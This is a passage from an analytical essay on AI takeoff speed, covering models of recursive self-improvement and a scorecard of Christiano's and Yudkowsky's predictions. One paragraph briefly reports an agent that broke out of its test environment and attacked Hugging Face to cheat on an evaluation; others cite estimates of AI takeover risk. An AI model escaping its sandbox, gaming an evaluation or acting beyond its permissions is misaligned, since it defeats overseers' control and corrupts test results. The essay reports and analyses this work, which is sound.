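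Only the most favorable combination reaches the threshold, and it compares figures from two people who used different methods. These returns also apply to researchers' output, and they fall by almost half if labor contributes 55% of research progress, as in Greenblatt's formula. METR's evidence therefore narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. It would change the verdict more if the doubled pace meant that efficiency was growing much faster than threefold a year relative to research effort. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would help show whether it is, but they are secret.

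### What the other models require

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to adding up all research effort as if it were interchangeable. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

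AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people still slow overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same computers have to cover more tasks and there are no additional AI researchers. Acceleration requires the return for efficiency and the return for capability to each exceed 1.

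The efficiency return is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research inputs, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Tadepalli derives the capability return, 3.45, from METR's time horizons. In this model, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires humans. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) would raise the capability return to about 4.1, but this makes little difference because efficiency is the tighter limit.

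When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. That isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the published evidence. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration never occurred when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, and it occurred 85% of the time when growth was in the fastest fifth.

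Tadepalli's results look more favorable than those of Cunningham and colleagues because they describe the long run, as AI takes over nearly all the tasks. Both put the basic return at about 1, but Cunningham and colleagues ask how much today's AI adds to research effort. Their product is about 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, because people and experiments still provide much of that effort. The loop could therefore become strong enough to sustain itself later even if it is too weak now.

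In an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the point where AI does all the research, then weigh the feedback loop against diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares their estimate of the return to software research with other published estimates. The central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4.

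The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that equations for AI progress such as *dA*/*dt* = *kA*<sup>2</sup> reach infinity on a finite date only because they treat feedback as instantaneous. In reality, each new AI has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, a term also used for nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

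Ord's result makes a literal singularity much less likely, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because progress can still be extraordinarily fast. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the ability of the last. Ability that starts at 2 would rise to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years.

| Model | What it requires | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | (*λ*/*β*) × *r* × *c* above 1 | About 0.56 on the central figures, and probably rising |
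| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |
| Forethought | Return to software research above 1 once AI does all the research | 1 to 4 |
| Ord | For infinite growth by a finite date, a generation time that shrinks towards zero fast enough | Highly unlikely |

### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes ten hours, two of which require a human. If AI does the other eight instantly, the project still takes two hours, so AI can make it at most five times as fast, however capable it becomes. If AI works ten times as fast as a human on those eight hours, the project takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

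This limit assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, people can also make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated work, for example by running many extra analyses when there is too little time to think about each one. The greatest possible speed-up is then

(1/*h*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *h* is the share of tasks that only humans can do and *σ* is again substitutability, this time between research tasks.

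| Human-only share | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 2,167 |

Research approaches these ceilings only when AI labor is almost unlimited. But the fivefold limit is less secure than it sounds. It rises to 62-fold if tasks can substitute for one another moderately well, and it doubles even with no substitution if AI learns to do half of the remaining human work. The loop eventually stops if the human share of the work stays fixed, but it may not if that share keeps shrinking.

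### Computing power for experiments and training

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a shortage could weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and similar work, and only 10% for final training runs.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson argues that limited computing power is less of an obstacle than it seems. Estimates of how well labor can replace equipment come mainly from other industries, and he thinks AI researchers would be more flexible because they could choose better experiments and design them more carefully. He concludes that there is a good chance computing power will not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages.

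The evidence can't yet settle whether the speed-up can sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and computers to estimate how well one replaces the other, and their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Anson Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

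Computing power for training may limit progress even if computing power for experiments doesn't, because some improvements to algorithms help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further adds nothing until the company gets more training compute. Such a dependence on training compute would weaken the assumption behind the 15% threshold that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable.

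AI may also speed up only part of software research. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by half, and then progress returns to the rate at which the other procedure improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It would look like acceleration early on, especially if AI starts by improving what is easiest to test.

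Money can loosen these limits, because more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pay for more chips and data. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this economic loop adds to the research loop, so the two together can sustain acceleration even when neither could alone. The economic loop already operates at Anthropic, but it is slower than the research loop because chips, power plants and data centers take time to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first quarter of 2026.

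### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam thinks AI's impressive results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

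Naam's estimate draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central figures imply that the loop falls short of sustaining itself by a factor of less than two. More cautious inputs produce a much larger gap. Kwa's uplift of 2.5, spread over the same 16 points, gives a return of 5.7%, or 3.1% if labor counts as 55% of research. The loop would then fall short by a factor of about five. Replacing Kwa's uplift with 1.4, the lowest median in METR's survey, would raise that factor to about thirteen.

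Naam's estimate is therefore reasonable for the first half of 2026. It is a poorer guide to what will happen next if the loop is getting stronger, because a loop that is five times too weak crosses the threshold after its strength doubles two or three times. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report has since made a substantial speed-up at Anthropic likely, but a one-time speed-up is not runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

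Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that so much depends on whether the speed-up can sustain itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has grown skeptical that discussions of AI safety should center on an explosion. He had already written in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without one. Christiano's slow takeoff doesn't require a self-sustaining loop either.

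### Lambert's friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expects momentous changes from AI within a few years. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert argued that recursive self-improvement requires three things: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each model must bring larger improvements than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three conditions from being met, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

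A loop can sustain itself despite losses. Yudkowsky's uranium pile loses many neutrons, yet its chain reaction can still grow. The equation already includes losses, with *λ* accounting for duplicated work and *β* for ideas that become harder to find. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses are large enough to bring the product below 1.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Whether Lambert's prediction of linear progress holds depends on the scale used. Since 2024, the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially.

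In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) added in September that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern. Their staff were already anxious before they began working with thousands of agents at once, and the dangers that many people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. These points are a good reason to distrust polls of employees, but a weaker objection to METR's main evidence, which comes from the models' test scores.

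### Narayanan's distinction between tasks and research

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating research. A researcher who gives twenty programming jobs to agents may save most of a week, but still chooses the question, notices when a result looks wrong and decides when to abandon an idea. If AI never learns to do these things, the share of the work that only humans can do will stop shrinking and will continue to limit the speed-up.

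Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest reply in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and thinks this will lead to superintelligence by 2030. His main reason is that AI improves fastest where computers can check the results, as they can in much of AI research. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

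Critics replied that most of the work is choosing the right measure. One of them, Cindy Wu, argues in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that turning vague goals into something an AI can pursue without cheating takes data and well-designed training environments. Patel proposes measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that breakthroughs in one area tend to help in others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it proved useful for much else.

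In a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, Patel also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This supports his view that AI could automate much of the work on data, at least for initial training. It is less clear whether the same holds for later training on medicine, law or other subjects where experts have to judge the answers.

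Patel's replies make it likely that AI will take over a large part of research, but they don't show that the human part will disappear. His forecast may hold even if it doesn't. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. A sixfold speed-up would be enough for that, and it could happen once without sustaining itself.

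In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion while it withheld the best evidence. That commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the company's figures. But the condition for acceleration doesn't require an AI that improves itself alone. A company in which people direct thousands of AI agents could also meet it, as long as better AI raises research effort enough.

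Experts familiar with these arguments still disagree about the result, though less than one might expect. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Signs that the loop sustains itself

Some signs would show that the loop is strengthening, while others would show that it has crossed the threshold. By early December 2026, the evidence was mostly of the weaker kind:

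| Sign | Seen so far? |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up progress at a leading laboratory. | Probably, at Anthropic. |
| Laboratories devote far more of their research computing to AI that does research. | Yes, at OpenAI. |
| AI does a growing share of research tasks, including choosing what to study. | Partly. AI does much of the programming, but people still choose most of the questions. |
| Each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. | Not on most estimates. |
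| Efficiency grows faster than research inputs. | Unclear. Tadepalli's estimate of the ratio is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. |
| Several doublings in a row each take less time than the last. | No. |
| Progress keeps speeding up when computing power and staff stop growing. | No laboratory has provided a test. |

Mowshowitz notes that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up have risen quickly, from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to the later figures of 1.7 and 1.9. This could be an early sign of continuing acceleration. But the estimates use different sets of models, and much of the increase may come from better evidence about the same step.

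Anthropic could make the share of automated research easier to track. Tadepalli reports that the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining human work is shrinking or consists of a few tasks that AI makes no progress on.

Outsiders can also watch public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's *Notes* describe a study that sorts the speedrun's improvements into human and AI contributions. Such a contest shows whether AI finds new methods itself, but it is weaker evidence about large models, where experiments cost far more.

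The clearest test would be a period when a laboratory's computing power and staff stayed roughly constant. If each improvement still came sooner than the last, the speed-up would be sustaining itself. If progress slowed, the speed-up of 2026 would have depended on a growing supply of chips and people. Laboratories are expanding too fast to run this test deliberately, but a long chip shortage or a fall in investment could create the same conditions.

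## Scoring what each side predicted

People have been declaring a winner in the takeoff debate since at least 2024, when a commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that slow takeoff had largely won. Many of these verdicts are based on progress that both sides allowed for. The score depends on the smaller number of predictions where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and on new forecasts that could make the takeoff fast by Christiano's own definition.

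### Claims that takeoff has begun

The best-known claim is from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He wrote that AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that the money AI earned was paying for more data centers, and that robots might one day build more robots. He compared progress to an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve".

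Every exponential looks like that from any point along it, including world output growing at 3% a year, so the image would fit a century without a takeoff equally well. Altman's more specific statements are easier to check. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could find new insights, and the year's mathematical results proved him right, though Yudkowsky's view also allowed for them. He also wrote that scientists were reporting two or three times their old productivity. Such reports can be wrong. In METR's trial that same spring, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

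Altman went further in July 2026, after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group objected that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down. This is a fair objection to calling the AI independent, but a slow takeoff doesn't require AI to have its own goals, and neither the break-in nor the objection is much evidence about takeoff speed.

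A more careful argument took place on LessWrong in 2025, under a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. It concerned Yudkowsky's 2008 chart, which placed the village idiot and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence. Shlegeris called the chart the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been, because AI had spent years moving through the human range. Adam Scholl read it as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, and Shlegeris agreed that this was its point. But Yudkowsky then confirmed that he had also been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

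One participant thought it too early to call this a mistake. Until December 2024 the best language models could barely reason, and eight months later two of them reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. Going from there to superintelligence in a few years would still be fast, though far slower than people had in mind before 2020. In 2015 Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that was more than three years after GPT-4, and no engineering project on that scale has followed.

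### The reply that nothing has doubled yet

Scholl also asked what evidence could have settled the old debate. No four-year doubling of world output had occurred or visibly begun. By Christiano's definition, takeoff had not started, so there had not yet been much chance to see whether it would be slow.

Someone answered that takeoff had begun, but not under the conditions people used to imagine, since AI was better than most humans at some things and worse at others. The reply was that Christiano's argument concerned AI's effect on society. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful AI arrived, and this had clearly not happened by 2025. So anyone who thinks takeoff has begun, or who expects superintelligence within a few years, is describing something close to what Christiano called a fast takeoff.

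The output figures support this, since growth of 3.1% is far below the 50% a year that Christiano suggested for the intermediate stage. But he also described that stage more loosely. In September 2021 he told Yudkowsky that by "things get crazy" he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmakers bidding up the price of their inputs, and soaring valuations that let AI companies put a significant fraction of world output into research. He didn't expect steel production to be rising by then.

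The investment Christiano expected is arriving, as Anthropic's spending commitments and hoped-for valuation show, but the growth he expected is not. The reply is right that this isn't yet his slow takeoff, but it would be wrong to conclude from ordinary growth that nothing he predicted has come true.

### The reply that the dispute was about self-improving AI

One reply to the commenter who declared slow takeoff the winner in 2024 said that nobody expected sudden progress until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. Its author was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but knew of no one who had made strong predictions about the period before then, so the smoothness settled little. The author also offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, reasoning that AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value and that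 automated research would widen the gap.

This is a mostly accurate account of Yudkowsky's position before 2020. *Hard Takeoff* put the decisive break at the point where AI understands AI theory as human researchers do. In 2021 Yudkowsky still said the system that ends the world might be the first to cross the threshold for a chain reaction. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without being AGI. He could imagine self-driving cars, far better coding assistants, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry by then.

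The reply is wrong about the other side. Christiano begins his 2018 essay by saying that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. He made strong predictions about that period, which the reply leaves out. Someone who predicts that AI will become steadily more useful and valuable deserves some credit when it does.

Yudkowsky also made a few claims about the earlier period. In 2021 he said that AI's mediocre stage of self-improvement would last a month at most, and it has already lasted longer. He also said that trillions of dollars in both AI revenue and AI investment sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, mainly because regulation would stop AI from earning that much. Revenue is still far below that level, so this prediction remains open.

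The reply also becomes weaker as AI takes on more research. In 2024 its critics pointed out that AI was already helping to design chips, write code and generate training data, but its author accepted only that "a tiny bit" of research automation was happening. Two years later, METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The period in which the two sides should differ, according to the reply, has probably begun. It began gradually, as Christiano expected, though the loop of AI improving AI probably can't yet sustain itself.

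### What Christiano and Yudkowsky risked in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 discussion looking for something to bet on. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants" to improve gradually until they sped up programming a great deal before the end. He guessed that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would quickly reach some level under $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two.

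Christiano correctly predicted that AI coding revenue would grow, but he greatly underestimated how fast. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 would bring it to $320 million in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn $131 billion in annualized revenue, and although coding accounts for only part of that, even 1% of the total would be about four times the $320 million. Yudkowsky declined to make a narrower prediction, so the outcome does little to help or hurt his score.

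Christiano also proposed that once AI's output is comparable to that of humans, the speed of the final stage of takeoff depends on how long AI takes to double its impact. He estimated about a year, rather than weeks. If revenue is a fair measure of impact, the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter, about 4.8-fold a year, means a doubling every 5.3 months. October's slower rate means one every 8.7 months. Both are shorter than the year he estimated, but still months rather than weeks.

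But he also described how smooth progress might end. AI might make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again after another three months. If that pattern continued, the remaining time after the first doubling would be

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Christiano offered this as an illustration, and it concerned the whole field, whereas METR's estimate covers one company. Still, such a takeoff would be continuous, consistent with his argument, but almost certainly fast by his definition, because there would not be time for the world economy to double over four years. This combination arises most easily when AI research accelerates early.

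Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about investment. Christiano thought the most powerful AI would come from an industry that had already put trillions of dollars into the same technology, which would make it hard for one project to surprise the rest. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' plane and the first nuclear reactor were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields. He thought someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. So far, the strongest AI has come from the approach that attracts the most money, which favors Christiano. Yudkowsky had called that outcome imaginable but a little less likely, so it is only modest evidence against him.

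A participant in the 2025 thread reread part of the discussion and scored it mildly in Christiano's favor, because Christiano had expected larger revenue and investment before AGI and smoother progress in coding. But the participant thought Christiano had been wrong to expect the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its large markup to competitors. That matters a little for takeoff, because Christiano's case relies on competitors moving quickly into profitable markets.

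### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The clearest bet Christiano and Yudkowsky found was on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the probability at 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also put the probability of AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests at 4%.

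According to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would concede if someone credibly and publicly announced that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. OpenAI and Google both announced such results that month, so Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. Each system solved five of the six problems but missed the last, which counted as the hardest under the rules of the bet, so the event given a 4% chance, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen.

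Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand, and had no other evidence, should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. Several readers thought a factor of two was too large for guesses that each man had spent at most a few hours on, and Christiano largely agreed.

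He had also written down what a gold medal would do to his view of takeoff. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where companies direct their engineers than on the steady growth of models. Going from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of

(0.5 / 0.5) / (0.3 / 0.7) = 2.3

Christiano's revenue rule, applied to the growth since 2023, gives about equally strong evidence for slow takeoff, so by his numbers the two roughly cancel. The Olympiad result should count for somewhat less than 2.3, since he said a gold without the hardest problem would change his view less.

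We learn little from the bet about why the two men disagree. Christiano warned in advance that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in proving theorems by machine, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his argument for continuity was about crowded fields with a lot of money at stake. A slightly weaker result also came first, when a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Christiano was wrong about the date, but the order of events fits his general view.

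Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to their real dispute when they discussed growth. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance that before 2045 automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row. Four years of 10% growth add up to only 46%, so he could have won a bet on this without the economy doubling in four years. Yudkowsky would have won once four such years became impossible, for example if growth jumped to 50% after a year below 10%. They never settled on terms, partly because Yudkowsky could hardly win before the world was about to end.

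### Kokotajlo's conflict between short timelines and slow takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in 2021 that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense needs time. He argued that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the economy would be doubling in 2029, would have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and would probably have been accelerating already when he wrote. The economy wasn't accelerating, so people had to give up either the early date or the slow takeoff. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra mostly concluded that AI was further away, while Kokotajlo mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. He recalled Christiano saying that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

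The conflict also affects the economic argument for slow takeoff, which assumes that investors see large profits coming and compete for them early. If AGI was less than a decade away in 2021, the AI industry was badly underinvesting then. If investors can miss something so large, the kind of surprise Yudkowsky expected might be possible.

We can now check Kokotajlo's example. Given the IMF's figures for 2025 to 2027, world output would have to grow by 81% in 2028 to double between 2025 and 2028. Anyone who still expects superintelligence around 2030 therefore has good reason to expect a fast takeoff by the output definition. In 2021, Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff by that definition at about 85%, compared with 70% for a hard takeoff in a more intuitive sense.

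Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a further reason in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed. A four-year doubling requires several conditions to hold. Someone has to build AI that is powerful enough to double the economy but does not lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies then have to use it widely, and governments have to let them. If there were five such conditions, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before it, there would be only a 33% chance that all five held. The 80% figure is invented, but Christiano's definition does require more than gradual progress.

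OpenAI seems to ignore the conflict in its strategy. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes the company as assuming that the safest path combines an early arrival with a slow takeoff. This is coherent if "slow" means that AI's abilities rise continuously, perhaps over several years. Combining an early arrival with a four-year doubling of output is much harder, and by late 2026 it is nearly impossible if AGI arrives before 2029.

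### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

Christiano gave his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year in November 2026, assuming that developers don't slow down. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, also told Patel that people would have very little chance of controlling such AI. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. A takeover before any four-year doubling would count as a fast takeoff regardless of output.

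Suppose superintelligence does arrive by November 2027, and people keep control. If output doubles in 2028, the takeoff is clearly fast. It can be slow only if the first one-year doubling comes later and growth is already extraordinary in between:

| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| January 2029 | 81% in 2028 |
| January 2030 | 37% a year in 2028 and 2029 |
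| January 2031 | 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2032 | 19% a year from 2028 to 2031 |

The last row is possible if factories, power plants and permits slow economic growth for years after superintelligence exists. The takeoff would then pass Christiano's test even though superintelligence already existed when the four-year doubling began. He expected that doubling to come from weaker AI and to give people warning of what was coming.

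A rough calculation shows how much his forecast matters. Assume a 90% chance of a fast takeoff if superintelligence arrives within a year, and otherwise keep the 30% he gave before the Olympiad result. The total probability of a fast takeoff is

(1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 50%

Replacing the 30% with 45%, in line with his later estimate, raises the total to 60%. These are not his figures, and they assume that nobody slows down. But they suggest that the best-known advocate of slow takeoff should now consider a fast one at least as likely by his own definition. In 2021 he said that some of the assumptions behind his prediction would have failed if everything happened by 2025. Superintelligence in 2027 would come only two years after that.

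The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects even faster progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains the two milestones the group distinguishes. A Superhuman AI Researcher could take over AI research, while a Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. In its update of November 10, 2026, the group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, a member of the group, told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

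Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting. He describes the new forecasts as responses to METR's report on Anthropic, and argues that much of the report's news should have changed people's minds months earlier. The forecasts therefore mostly show how several people read the same evidence, and are not independent evidence of a fast takeoff.

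Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He disagrees with Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves AI so quickly on a fixed stock of computers that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil told Patel that this is 10–20% likely over the next three years. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

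On Erdil's median, a slow takeoff is still easily possible. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2040, the four-year doubling would not have to begin until January 2036, so growth could stay ordinary for another nine years. In Christiano's simple model, where AI output adds to human output, AI output would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year from today's $131 billion for the one-year doubling to begin around 2040. World output would have grown about eightfold in the four years before that, which would clearly count as a slow takeoff.

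The same rough calculation gives the following probabilities of a fast takeoff. The third column assumes a 90% chance of a fast takeoff if very powerful AI arrives this early. The last column assumes 50%, for readers who expect long delays before such AI changes the economy. In both columns, the chance of a fast takeoff stays at 30% if such AI doesn't arrive this early.

| Forecaster | Chance of very powerful AI soon | Fast takeoff, short delays | Fast takeoff, long delays |
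|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 33% within a year | 50% | 37% |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 35% before 2028 | 51% | 37% |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 65% before 2028 | 69% | 43% |
| Erdil | about 20% before 2029 | 42% | 34% |

The assumption about delays matters as much as the choice of forecaster. Someone who expects AI to need years to build factories and get permits could accept the AI Futures Project's most aggressive figure and still lean towards a slow takeoff by the output definition. Even then, Kokotajlo's point of no return could come well before the doubling.

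### The scorecard

In the last column, "continuity" means that the result favors Christiano's side and "fast" means that it favors Yudkowsky's.

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened by late 2026 | Which side it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will pass quickly from village idiot to Einstein. | Yudkowsky, 2008 | It has taken years, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. | Continuity |
| World output will double over four years before it doubles in one. | Christiano, 2018 | Neither doubling has happened, and growth is about 3%. | Neither yet, but fast if superintelligence comes by 2028 |
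| Weaker AI will already have made the world crazy. | Christiano, 2018 | Investment is enormous, but growth is ordinary. | Continuity, slightly |
| Growth will stay around 5% a year until the world ends. | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Growth has stayed ordinary, as Christiano also expected at this stage. | Neither |
| Coding assistants will improve gradually, with revenue doubling each year. | Christiano, 2021 | They improved by steps, and revenue grew much faster. | Continuity, with the pace wrong |
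| AI will be mediocre at improving itself for a month or less before it is great at it. | Yudkowsky, 2021 | The mediocre stage has lasted at least a year. | Continuity |
| The decisive AI may be a prototype outside the main line of investment. | Yudkowsky, 2021 | The strongest AI comes from the best-funded approach. | Continuity, slightly |
| Nvidia will lose its large markup. | Christiano, 2021 | He was apparently wrong. | Fast, very slightly |
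| AI will win Olympiad gold by 2025. | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Two systems reached gold standard in July 2025. | Fast, by a factor of 2 at most |
| If AGI comes within ten years, takeoff will probably be fast. | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Forecasts have moved closer while growth has not risen. | Fast, if the forecasts are right |
| AI will find new insights in 2026. | Altman, 2025 | AI settled famous problems in mathematics. | Neither |
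| Superintelligence has a one-in-three chance within a year. | Christiano, 2026 | Open until November 2027. | Fast, if it happens |
| AI has a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Open until the end of 2027. | Fast, if it happens |
| Full automation will come around 2040. | Erdil, 2026 | Open. | Continuity, if it happens |
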